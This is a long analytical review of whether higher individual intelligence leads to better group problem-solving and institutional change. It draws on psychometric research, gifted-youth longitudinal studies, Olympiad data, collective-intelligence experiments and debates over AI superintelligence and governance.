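# Does Greater Individual Intelligence Improve Collective Problem-Solving and Institutional Change?

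## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Psychologists use "intelligence" to mean a general ability to reason, learn and solve unfamiliar problems. People who score higher on tests of it tend to do better at school and at work. Many people conclude from this that a society of more intelligent people would also solve more of its shared problems, such as poverty, pollution or bad government. That conclusion needs its own argument, because a society acts through groups and rules, and one person's ability to work out an answer differs from a city's ability to put it into effect.

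The claim has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, raising intelligence far enough will improve collective outcomes, whatever else stays the same. In the weak form, more intelligence helps, other things equal, so of two societies alike in wealth, laws and interests, the one with the more able people will do somewhat better. Something can help without being enough, as fertiliser raises yields on most fields but cannot grow wheat without rain. Evidence for the weak form therefore does not establish the strong form, although the two are easily confused.

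The difference matters for what people expect of AI. If the strong form is true, whoever builds a very intelligent machine has more or less built the remedy for bad government too. In *The Gentle Singularity*, written as head of the AI company OpenAI, Sam Altman called intelligence and energy the "fundamental limiters on human progress" and mentioned good governance in brackets. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough*, denied that a shortage of intelligence is what holds economies back. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, written as head of the rival company Anthropic, rejected both the idea that superior intelligence would solve everything at once and the idea that it would add very little.

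### Intelligence, g and IQ

A much-cited definition comes from a statement that the psychologist Linda Gottfredson drafted for the *Wall Street Journal*. Gottfredson (1994), in *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, described intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning quickly from experience. She invited 131 researchers to sign. A hundred replied in time and 52 signed. Of the 48 who declined, 7 said that the statement did not represent the mainstream, and 4 of the decliners objected to its conception of intelligence. So the definition has broad support, though not everybody's. (The statement also made claims about differences between ethnic groups. Those remain contested, and the definition does not depend on them.)

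Gottfredson said explicitly that intelligence tests do not measure creativity, character or personality. In ordinary speech, however, "smart" often includes good judgement, tact and even honesty. If "more intelligent" meant "better at everything that matters, including caring about other people", the strong claim would be nearly true by definition. The claim can be tested only with a narrower definition, so here individual intelligence means a person's or a system's ability to solve new problems and learn across many kinds of task.

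People who do well on one mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as arithmetic or puzzles made of shapes. Psychologists call the common factor behind these scores g. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, g typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in intelligence tests, and it predicts school results, job performance, income and length of life.

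Researchers still disagree about what g is. The usual view is that g is a real attribute of a person that causes good performance on all the tests. The rival view, which the same paper discusses, is that g is a consequence of the test scores and summarizes them roughly as a price index summarizes prices. This matters for the thought experiment of a more intelligent population. If g is a cause, raising it should improve performance on every kind of task. If g is a summary, there is no such attribute to raise, and one would have to improve memory, attention, verbal skill and other abilities separately, with no guarantee that gains in one would spread to the others.

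IQ is a score on such tests, scaled so that the mean is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread, is 15. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about 2% score above 130. The scale is relative, so if everyone became more able by the same amount, the average would still be 100 once test makers rescaled the test. IQ data therefore show how people of different ability fare relative to one another, which is not quite the evidence needed to test the claim about societies.

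In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test", a line sceptics sometimes use to dismiss all this. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* points out that Boring meant this narrow definition as a starting point for rigorous discussion, not as his conclusion. The tests are useful because they predict things outside the test room. How well they predict is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the outcome being predicted.

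The same word may also cover machines, because AI models show a similar regularity. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compared models on eight benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and found that scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated. In a core set of five benchmarks and 19 models, one factor captured 90% of the variance. The pattern remained after removing the general improvement of models over time. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor, which captured 75% of the variance across 156 language models and ten benchmarks, but interpreted it partly as a warning that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

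*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) goes further and holds that any such factor in language models has nothing in common with human g. The paper attributes it to correlations in the training data, the models' architecture, their sensitivity to the wording of prompts and the way software splits text into pieces. It presents this as a theorem, but the formula doesn't specify how the four ingredients combine, so it reads more like a list of possible causes than a proof. The objection is still a strong one against giving a model an IQ and treating it as a person's, but it is weaker against the modest usage needed here, in which one system is more intelligent than another if it solves new problems better across many kinds of task.

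### Reading a correlation

Much of the evidence about intelligence is reported as correlations. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. It is calculated by converting each person's two scores into standard deviations above or below the average, multiplying them, and averaging the products across everyone. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means that either score determines the other exactly.

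Squaring r gives the share of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) that two measures have in common. If the correlation between IQ and some outcome is r = 0.3, then r² = 0.09, so 9% of the variance is shared and 91% is related to other things, including measurement error. Someone with an IQ of 115, one standard deviation above the mean, has a predicted outcome 0.3 standard deviations above the mean. If both quantities follow a bell curve, a person in the upper half on IQ has about a 60% chance of being in the upper half on the outcome, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. This advantage would add up over thousands of hiring decisions, but IQ would still be a poor predictor of any one person's outcome.

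Job performance provides a real example, and a reason to be cautious about older estimates. In 1998, Schmidt and Hunter estimated the correlation between general cognitive ability and job performance at 0.51. Sackett and colleagues later reanalyzed twentieth-century data and lowered the estimate to 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) found a correlation of 0.22 in twenty-first-century data. These correlations correspond to shared variance of 26%, about 10% and about 5%, respectively.

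Even a strong correlation among individuals does not establish what happens to a group. Some of what a person gains from intelligence is an advantage over other people. If a firm has one post to fill, the abler candidate gets it, but making every candidate abler does not create a second post. Other gains spread, as when someone invents a better pump and the whole town gets water from it. A correlation between IQ and income mixes the two kinds of gain. It also doesn't show which way causation runs, or whether a third factor, such as a comfortable childhood, drives both measures.

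### Institutions and institutional change

The other half of the claim concerns institutions, the lasting rules that shape how people deal with one another. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time*, the economic historian Douglass North (1993) defined institutions as "the humanly devised constraints that structure human interaction". He counted three components: formal rules such as laws and constitutions, informal norms and conventions, and the way people enforce both.

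North distinguished institutions, which are the rules of the game, from organisations, which are the players. A city's water authority is an organisation. The law that sets the price of water is an institution, and so are a local habit of leaving the bill unpaid and the authority's practice of cutting off (or never cutting off) those who do not pay.

Institutional change means a change in any of these, and they change at different speeds. North observed that a legislature can rewrite a law overnight, while norms usually shift only gradually. A country that copies another's formal rules will therefore get different results from them. A better law on paper is at most part of an improvement, so testing the claim about intelligence also requires looking at what people do after the law changes.

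North's account gives some support to the weak claim. He held that the most fundamental long-run source of change is learning, by individuals and by those who run organisations, and more intelligent people presumably learn faster. But he added that the direction of change depends on which kinds of knowledge people expect to be rewarded for. Where the rules reward piracy, he wrote, piratical organisations will come into existence. Under such rules, greater intelligence might well make people better at piracy. North also thought that those with the bargaining power to make new formal rules generally do so in their own interest, which is one reason why better rules can go unadopted for a long time.

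### Finding, agreeing and carrying out

Collective problem-solving consists of three tasks that the phrase "solving a social problem" groups together. Somebody has to find a solution, meaning an arrangement that would work if people adopted it. Enough of the people whose consent matters have to agree on it. Somebody then has to carry it out, with money, staff, materials and, at times, force.

Fukuyama drew a similar division in *What's Wrong with Public Policy Education* (The American Interest, 2018), between defining the problem, developing a solution and implementing it. He treated building coalitions as part of implementation, but separating agreement from execution is useful here because persuading a parliament takes different resources from laying a pipe.

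His examples show how efforts fail at different points. He described a group in India that campaigned for electric cars to cut carbon emissions. He argued that the switch would have increased emissions because the country relied on coal for its additional electricity. This was a failure of finding, and harder thinking at the start would have helped. With a carbon tax, the difficulty is in agreeing. A wide range of economists consider it the most efficient way to cut emissions, but it has made no progress for years because oil companies, truckers and ordinary drivers do not want to pay more for fuel.

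Clean water for a poor city is Fukuyama's most developed case. An engineer at a leading AI firm had suggested, in a presentation he attended, that artificial general intelligence would soon be able to provide it. Fukuyama replied that people already know what a good municipal water system looks like, and that the obstacles are political and social. Sorted by task, with the remedies added as plausible guesses, they look like this:

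| Who stands in the way, and why | Task obstructed | What might remove the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Residents, who do not want to pay more for water | Agreeing | Lower charges for poor households, or a subsidy |
| Unionised workers at the water authority, who fear losing their jobs to automation | Agreeing, then carrying out if they stay on to run the system | Job guarantees, retraining, severance pay |
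| Business owners, who do not want the streets torn up | Agreeing | Work in stages, compensation for lost trade |
| The finance minister, who has other priorities and cannot raise taxes | Agreeing on priorities, carrying out for want of money | A loan or grant, a change of priorities |
| Armed water mafias, who buy water cheaply and resell it at extortionate prices | Carrying out | Effective policing, or a way to buy them out |

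No row in the table falls under finding, at least as far as the engineering goes. None of the objectors has made a mistake in reasoning. The worker who expects to lose a job is probably right, and a cleverer worker would see it sooner. Raising everyone's intelligence by the same amount would not change these people's reasons to object, but it would help them argue their case better.

The example is weaker than it looks in one respect, though, because the city lacks what Fukuyama calls "an implementation plan", and people find plans by thinking. An ingenious enough planner might find a set of charges, job guarantees and building schedules that leaves most of the objectors better off. Fukuyama's earlier essay allows for this because its stages loop back, so studying who opposes Option A may lead the reformer to design Option B. He grants that a superintelligent machine might understand the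 obstacles but says it would have no way of overcoming them, and he gives no argument for this that would cover the residents or the shopkeepers.

Fukuyama's case is stronger at the bottom of the table. Compensating everybody takes money that the minister may not have. Any system that delivered cheap water to every house would end the mafias' trade, and buying them out requires someone who can stop them from demanding more money later. Intelligence may help a government raise money or police a city, but it does not by itself supply the cash or the officers. The example is a composite that names no city, and Fukuyama does not say how often each obstacle decides the outcome, so it shows how the strong claim could fail but not how often it does.

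### What would count as evidence

Because the strong form is a claim of sufficiency, one clear counterexample should refute it. This would be a place where highly able people knew of a workable solution and had time to adopt it, but did not. A defender can always reply that those people were not intelligent enough, so the claim is testable only if its defenders say in advance how much more intelligence is needed and how soon the improvement should follow. Good evidence for the claim would be gains in intelligence that improved outcomes even where interests clashed and money, law and force stayed the same. Evidence against it would include known remedies that go unused for decades in societies with many able people, and very able groups that fail whenever their members gain from letting the group down.

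The best test of the weak form would be an experiment that randomly assigns people of differing ability to groups, so that other things are equal, and then measures what the groups achieve. Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret because rich, well-run countries feed and school their children better, which may raise test scores, so institutions may be affecting intelligence rather than the reverse. Repeated findings of no effect would count against the weak form, as would signs that people use their extra ability to outwit one another. The size of the effect also matters, because a correlation of 0.1 between ability and some collective outcome would confirm the weak form even though other factors accounted for 99% of the variance. For practical purposes, the useful quantity is the marginal return to intelligence, Amodei's term for the extra result from a little more intelligence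 while the other inputs stay the same.

Evidence about one of the three tasks does not automatically apply to the others. An outstanding record of discovery is evidence that intelligence helps people find solutions, but it does not show whether the discoverers could have persuaded a finance minister or kept a water system running after it was built.

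## What exceptionally intelligent people have achieved

If intelligence helps people find solutions, the effect should be easiest to see among the most intelligent people. Several groups of researchers have tested children or teenagers, selected the highest scorers and recorded what they had done years later. The researchers measured ability before anyone had a career, so career success cannot have inflated the scores. It is still unclear how much of the later success came from intelligence and how much came from supportive parents, good schools or being labelled "gifted".

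### Terman's cohort and the two boys he rejected

In the 1920s, Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, began the first big study to follow children with very high IQs into adulthood, with 1,528 participants in California. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) reports that 27% of the men and 4% of the women in Terman's study earned doctorates, compared with about 1% of Americans in general.

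Terman's study is at least as famous for two boys who scored too low on his test to get in. William Shockley later shared the 1956 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on the transistor, and Luis Alvarez won the 1968 prize for work on elementary particles. Nobody in Terman's group ever won a Nobel. *Your IQ Matters Less Than You Think*, an article in *Nautilus*, counts this against IQ tests and adds that intelligence did not distinguish the group's successful members from the rest.

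Terman's failure to select any future Nobel laureates is less embarrassing than it looks. Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020) explain why in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold prevented Terman from identifying future Nobelists*. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one child in a million grows up to win a science Nobel and that Terman's 1,528 children were a hundred times as likely to do so. The expected number of laureates in the group would be 1,528 × 100/1,000,000, or about 0.15, and the chance of having none would be about 86%. A high cutoff also leaves many more children below it than above it, so there were more chances for a laureate to be among those he rejected.

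Terman's choice of test probably mattered too. Lubinski and Benbow (2006), in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*, describe the test as highly verbal and say that a test of mathematical reasoning would "undoubtedly" have identified both boys. Neither boy took such a test, so "undoubtedly" is too strong, but the general point is sound. Lubinski and Benbow estimate that even modern talent searches, which test mathematical and verbal reasoning, miss about half of the top 1% in spatial ability.

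Luck also affects any single childhood test score, and the children with the highest scores have, on average, had more of it. They tend to score closer to the mean on a second test, which statisticians call regression to the mean. In *Genius Revisited Revisited*, Gwern uses this effect and the rarity of Nobel prizes to explain why a New York elementary school for gifted children produced many well-paid graduates but no world-famous ones.

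### The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth

The psychologist Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Most of its participants had scored in the top 3% on an ordinary school test, which bunches bright children together near the maximum. At 12 or 13 they then took the SAT, an American college entrance exam for students four or five years older. At that age the SAT is hard enough to separate able children from exceptionally able ones. Lubinski and Benbow, who took over the study, give these results for its first three cohorts:

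| Early score | People in the cohort | Doctorate by about age 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 2,188 | About 25% |
| Top 1 in 200 | 778 | More than 30% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 501 | More than 50% |

"Doctorate" here includes degrees in medicine and law. The three cohorts come from different years, so part of the rise might reflect changes over time. But within each of the first two cohorts, the top quarter on the mathematics test also earned more doctorates, patents and tenured posts at leading universities than the bottom quarter.

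Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, repeated the comparison with more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1%, and reported it as odds ratios. Riot IQ's *Is very high intelligence more beneficial than moderately high intelligence* gives the ratios as 3.56 for doctorates and 3.01 for patents, but wrongly describes them as how many "times more likely" the top quarter was to succeed. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of the bottom quarter earned doctorates, their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 3.56 gives odds of 0.89, which is a 47% chance, so the top quarter would be a bit more than twice as likely to earn one. (For rare outcomes such as patents, the two ways of counting give closer answers.)

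Whether people hold patents depends heavily on the field they choose. By their mid-thirties, 14.5% of the top 1-in-10,000 group held at least one, compared with about 1% of American adults. But the figure was 26.6% among the students Lubinski and colleagues tracked from leading graduate programmes in mathematics, engineering and the physical sciences. Many of the gifted children had become doctors, lawyers or executives, who seldom invent anything patentable.

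The results for tenure are more mixed. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) reports that 4.1% of two top-1% cohorts had tenure at a major research university about four decades after they were first tested. Among people in the top 1 in 10,000, the figure was 7.5% for SMPY's group and 4.3% for a similar group from a Duke University programme. Although people at this level are a hundred times rarer than those in the top 1%, both groups' tenure rates were less than twice that of the top-1% cohorts. The ablest groups had had less time to earn tenure, however, so these figures may understate their advantage.

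SMPY cannot isolate the effect of intelligence, partly because Stanley wanted to nurture bright children as well as study them (Nature, 2016). Many participants took accelerated courses, and Lubinski and Benbow report that those who had more acceleration later produced more scientific publications than their intellectual peers. Better education could explain part of the gap between high and very high scorers, but probably not all of it, because Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) found that patents and scientific papers still rose with early scores among people with the same level of degree.

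The figures for women suggest that achievement depends on more than ability. Only 4% of Terman's women earned doctorates, as did 5% of women in the top 1% of a study that began in 1960. In SMPY's first two cohorts, from the 1970s, 24% of women did. Men's rates stayed between 27% and 30% throughout. The studies chose their participants in different ways, but the rise more plausibly reflects changes in what universities, employers and families allowed and expected women to do than a severalfold increase in gifted women's ability. Among women of roughly the same ability, the doctorate rate rose fivefold or sixfold as these conditions changed. By comparison, the rate was roughly twice as high for people in the top 1 in 10,000 as for those in the top 1 in 100.

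### Equal scores in rich and poor countries

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students, lets researchers compare talented people across countries because everyone in a given year attempts the same six problems, for a maximum of 42 points. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) used databases of mathematics doctorates and publications to trace all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000. They treated the score as a measure of problem-solving ability in the late teens, whether it came from natural talent, practice or both.

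After adjusting for year and country, they found that each additional point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. A participant who scored one standard deviation (11 points) above the mean was therefore about 11 percentage points more likely to earn a doctorate, a large difference given that only about 22% of all participants earned one. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as people with a PhD from a top-ten department, although only about 0.2% of participants, or roughly nine people, won it.

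A high score might also itself create opportunities, for instance by impressing a university. In the *Online Appendix* to their paper, Agarwal and Gaule say they cannot directly test whether scores cause later success.

Among people with the same score, participants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate than those from high-income countries. They also published 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations. (These two percentages come from a logarithmic scale, and a strict conversion would make the 34% about 29%.) Coming from a low-income country was associated with as large a drop in output as scoring 13 to 16 points lower in the contest, which is more than one standard deviation. This estimate divides each shortfall by the corresponding gain per point, and it is rough because the two sets of figures come from slightly different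 calculations.

Agarwal and Gaule could not establish why participants from poorer countries went on to publish less. Poorer countries tend to have weaker universities, and graduates there may need to earn money sooner. Contestants from these countries may also train harder for the Olympiad, so that the same score indicates somewhat less ability, or they may care less about mathematics for its own sake. When the researchers searched for medallists online, they did not find the missing mathematicians in other academic fields or in visible industry jobs. If participants from low- and middle-income countries had been as productive as those from rich ones, the whole group would have published about 10% more papers and received about 17% more citations.

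### Does ability stop mattering above some level?

According to the threshold hypothesis, intelligence contributes to creativity only up to a certain level, usually an IQ of about 120. Some studies of creativity tests support this. *Relationship between Divergent Thinking and Intelligence*, a study of Chinese children, cites earlier work in which intelligence and creativity were correlated among average children but not among gifted ones. In 2005, 79 academics signed a letter in *Science* saying there was little evidence that people with the very highest test scores had more successful scientific careers.

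Larger studies mostly fail to find an IQ threshold above which the link between intelligence and creativity weakens. In Kim's meta-analysis, summarised in *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking*, the correlation was 0.235 below an IQ of 120 and 0.201 above it, a difference that could be due to chance. Splitting the IQ scale into four bands gave mixed results. *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* (2020) reanalysed two studies with three methods and found no point at which the relationship changed. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, note that the studies supporting a threshold disagreed about where it was, and that several of them were small.

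Most of this research uses tests of divergent thinking, which ask people to produce many ideas or unusual ones, a much simpler task than inventing something. In the meta-analysis that Wai and Brown cite, intelligence had a correlation of only 0.16 with self-reported creative achievement, which means it explained less than 3% of the variance. Greater ability can help at every level of the scale and still explain very little of who achieves what.

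Restricted range can make it look as if extra intelligence stops mattering above some threshold, even when it doesn't. Among people in the top 1% of IQ, scores have a standard deviation of only about 4.7 points, compared with 15 in the whole population. Suppose that ability and achievement have a straight-line relationship, with a correlation of 0.31 in the whole population, the figure Sackett and colleagues estimated for job performance. Within the top 1%, the correlation would fall to about 0.10. Each extra IQ point would still bring the same average gain, but differences in health, effort and luck would have a much larger effect on achievement. This may explain why Terman's successful and unsuccessful adults had similar IQs.

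The other is a selection effect. Researchers often study people who have already succeeded, such as professors of physics. Someone can reach that position through exceptional ability, or through slightly less ability combined with exceptional persistence. Among professors, the less able therefore tend to be more persistent, so ability may seem unrelated to achievement even if it helped all of them get the job. Studies that select people as children and follow them into adulthood, as SMPY did, avoid this problem.

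Lubinski and Benbow's results support the claim that, in academic and technical careers, the advantage of greater ability continues to about the top 1 in 10,000, or an IQ of about 156. Their conclusion that, other things being equal, "more ability is always better" goes further than these results. One would also expect test scores to predict success best in these careers, because they require people to pass one exam after another.

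### Chollet's claim about IQs of 130 and 170

The AI researcher François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, put forward a stronger version of the threshold idea in 2017. Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* quotes the passage in full. Chollet wrote that there is no evidence that a person with an IQ of 170 is more likely to have a greater impact in their field than a person with an IQ of 130. He pointed out that the physicist Richard Feynman reported an IQ of 126 and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, 124. (The claim was part of an argument against runaway self-improvement in AI, to which Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).)

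None of the studies above compares people at exactly those two levels. By the normal curve, about one person in 650,000 scores 170 or more, and the hardest questions on ordinary tests correspond to scores well below that. So Chollet is right if he means only that nobody has measured the difference. But he also wrote that the link between IQ and success breaks down after a certain point, and SMPY researchers had already published evidence against that in 2006.

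Feynman's and Watson's IQ scores don't show that extra points make no difference to achievement, because we would also need to know how many people with the same scores achieved little. On the normal curve, a population of a million has about 21,400 people (2.1%) with an IQ between 130 and 145, and 1,350 (0.135%) with an IQ above 145. If 1 in 1,000 of the lower group made a breakthrough, and people in the higher group were five times as likely to, the lower group would make about 21 breakthroughs and the higher group about 7, or 24% of the total. A historian who checked the IQs of the people behind these breakthroughs would find mostly scores under 145, and might well conclude that the extra points had made no difference. The higher group would have to be nearly 16 times as productive per person to make half the breakthroughs.

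Agarwal and Gaule found that roughly one in 50 gold medallists at the mathematical Olympiad had won a major science prize, 40 times the rate for undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Yet medallists from all the science Olympiads made up only 5% of the winners of such prizes.

If everyone in the lower group moved into the higher one and matched its fivefold rate, the two groups together would make roughly four times as many breakthroughs. This estimate holds only if ability itself caused the higher rate, and if there were enough laboratories, money and worthwhile problems for everyone who moved up.

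### What the studies count as achievement

Patents, papers, doctorates, tenure and income are individual achievements that researchers can easily look up or ask about in a survey, but their value to other people varies widely. Tenured posts and some kinds of income are advantages over rivals rather than benefits to others. Lubinski and Benbow's list of outstanding accomplishments among the most gifted includes both the co-director of an organ-transplant centre that serves more than three million people and a professional poker player who earns more than $100,000 a year.

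Even publications, which add to shared knowledge, are an uncertain measure of public benefit. Agarwal and Gaule acknowledge that one might ask whether producing less mathematics harms anyone's welfare. They point to uses in weather simulation, cryptography and telecommunications, but describe this evidence as anecdotal. The $358 million in grants that SMPY's two oldest groups had raised by midlife is even harder to interpret, because the size of a grant does not show what the research produced.

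None of these studies was designed to measure whether gifted people improved an institution. A few participants reached positions where they might have done so, including a deputy assistant to a president of the United States. The published list includes that person's job title and area (national policy), but no policy that changed as a result of their work.

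## Whether groups of more intelligent people solve problems better

Engineers, officials and scientists tackle most shared problems in groups, so an able person's contribution depends partly on how colleagues use it. The psychologist Ivan Steiner used the term "process loss" for the gap between what a group could achieve and what it does achieve. If three people could write 21 pages a day between them but produce only 17 because they wait for one another and argue about wording, their process loss is four pages a day. More intelligent members could do more, but the group gets the full benefit only if its process loss does not grow too.

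The benefit also depends on the task. When people pack boxes, their contributions add up. A quiz team needs only one person who knows the answer, while climbers sharing a rope can go only as fast as the slowest of them. The table below shows what three people who can do 4, 6 and 11 units of work an hour would achieve on each kind of task with no process loss.

| Kind of task | Result at the start | If the middle member improves by 3 | If everyone improves by 3 |
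|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions add up | 21 | 24 | 30 |
| The best member suffices | 11 | 11 | 14 |
| The weakest member limits all | 4 | 4 | 7 |

Raising everyone's intelligence equally helps on every kind of task, but raising one person's may change nothing. Average IQ is therefore not always the right measure. If one good answer is enough, the highest IQ in the group should predict success better than the average, and if the weakest member limits the group, as in a roped climbing team, the lowest should. Woolley, Aggarwal and Malone (2015), in *Collective intelligence in teams and organizations*, accordingly recommend matching how a group works to the type of task.

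Even when one good answer is enough, the rest of the group has to recognise it. The most confident person in a discussion tends to have the most influence on the decision, but may not be the one who is right.

Older experiments show both the benefits of working in a group and their limits. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists several. In 1932, Shaw found that groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals did. On the problems that no one solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had rejected them. In 1952, Taylor and Faust tested people on a version of "twenty questions". Groups did better than individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. If each person had a 40% chance of succeeding alone and the group needed only one success, a pair would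 succeed 64% of the time and a group of four 87%. The lack of any such gain suggests that difficulties in working together considerably reduced the larger groups' performance, although twenty questions does not fit this simple model exactly.

### A general factor for groups

Those experiments compared groups with individuals. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) examined whether some groups are better than others at many kinds of task. The researchers randomly assigned 699 people to groups of two to five for two experiments. In the first, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations over limited resources, and then played checkers against a computer. The second had 152 groups and ended with an architectural design task.

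Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor accounted for 43% of the variance in the first experiment and 44% in the second, more than twice as much as the next factor. The researchers called it the collective intelligence factor, or c, by analogy with g. In the first experiment, a group's c score correlated at 0.52 with its performance at checkers, which was not used to calculate the score.

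The researchers then looked for features of the groups that went with a high c:

| Feature of the group | Correlation with c | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| Average IQ of members | 0.15 | 2% |
| Highest IQ in the group | 0.19 | 4% |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 | 5% |
| Average social perceptiveness | 0.26 | 7% |
| Unequal turn-taking in conversation | −0.41 | 17% |

Social perceptiveness here means the score on Reading the Mind in the Eyes, a test in which people look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes what the person pictured is thinking or feeling. Women scored higher on it than men, which accounted for most of the link between c and the proportion of women in a group. Members of some groups wore badges that recorded who was speaking, and the groups in which a few people did most of the talking had lower c scores. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction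 did not predict c.

Both IQ correlations in this study were positive, and they were statistically significant when the researchers combined the two experiments, so the study does not prove that members' intelligence doesn't matter, although people sometimes retell it that way. The correlations were not significant in the first experiment alone, but with 40 groups a correlation has to exceed about 0.31 to count as significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. On the design task, IQ had a correlation of 0.33 with the performance of 63 people who worked alone, and average IQ had a correlation of 0.18 with the performance of groups. The drop looks like process loss, but a difference of that size could also be due to chance.

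Random assignment makes the IQ results more trustworthy than most, because abler groups did not also start out with more money or better managers. The turn-taking result is less secure because researchers did not assign groups to talk equally. Poor performance may itself cause unequal talking, if most members of a struggling group fall silent and leave one person to carry on. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the eyes test measures vocabulary as well as the ability to read emotions, so verbal intelligence may explain some of the effect credited to social perceptiveness.

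### Replications by the same researchers and by others

Woolley and her collaborators have found the factor repeatedly. Engel, Woolley and colleagues (2014), in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, gave 68 groups of four an hour of tasks that included Sudoku, brainstorming and typing. About half the groups sat around a table, and the rest could communicate only by text chat. One factor accounted for 49% of the variance in the face-to-face groups and 41% in the online ones. Average scores on the eyes test predicted c about equally well in both, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.55, even though the online members never saw one another's eyes.

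The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence, c. How a group worked together best predicted c, followed by the members' individual skill and then the group's composition. Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021) reports that how a group works together is about twice as important as individual skill.

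That ratio is easy to overinterpret. Woolley's *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups* describes three aspects of process: members' effort, their strategy, and how well they match the work to each member's skills. The software that runs the test also records what each member does, and researchers calculate the process measures from these records. A group that works hard at a typing task will tend to score high on both effort and typing, so process may predict c partly because both are measured from the same hour of work. The benefit of matching work to skills also depends on how skilled the members are. A group that gives the mathematics to its best mathematician gains more if that person is very good.

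A further limitation is that Riedl and colleagues pooled only studies by their own circle, about half of them published. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) points out that most of the published studies left out of the analysis reached different conclusions. An earlier review, *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), covered 19 samples, seven of them from researchers independent of Woolley. Her circle reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt failed wholly or in part.

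Such a split is a bad sign, since other laboratories should also be able to find a real and general property of groups, but it doesn't settle the matter. The independent studies used only three to five tasks, while those by Woolley's circle used between five and eleven, and a general factor is hard to detect with three tasks. The studies that "failed" also had quite different results. LSE Business Review's *‘Collective intelligence’ is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (2017) describes work by Barlow and Dennis, who found no dominant factor in groups that communicated by text, although Engel and colleagues did find one in that condition. Two other researchers found a strong factor and concluded that it was simply IQ.

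*Smart groups of smart people* (Bates and Gupta, 2016) found, in three studies with 312 people, that individual IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences in performance between groups. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89, compared with the 0.15 that Woolley and colleagues reported. Turn-taking, social perceptiveness and the number of women had no significant effect.

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, attacked the factor from the opposite side. They reanalysed six samples, including Woolley's, and concluded that the data do not show a general factor that explains much of how groups perform across different tasks. In the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Crede argues that group performance depends on too many things, such as leadership, communication and decision-making skills, for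 one factor to predict it. (Woolley and two colleagues defended the factor in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018).)

The critics therefore disagree with each other. If Bates and Gupta are right, a group mostly needs intelligent members. Crede and Howardson's view implies instead that a manager cannot use IQ or any other single score to predict which group will do well at everything.

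### Which tasks reward intelligent members

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this disagreement. Woolley's first battery included moral judgements, planning a shopping trip and typing a text together. A high IQ gives no obvious advantage in coordinating the typing. The critics tended to use tasks closer to those in an IQ test, where IQ should matter more.

In a 2024 study, Rowe and colleagues gave 29 groups of Australian university students vocabulary questions, pattern puzzles, a memory task and a brainstorming problem. Two factors fitted the results better than one, and they resembled the familiar division in individual intelligence between acquired knowledge and reasoning about new problems. Individual and collective intelligence both correlated moderately (0.40 to 0.47) with students' marks for group assignments. However, with so few groups, these correlations are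 imprecise estimates.

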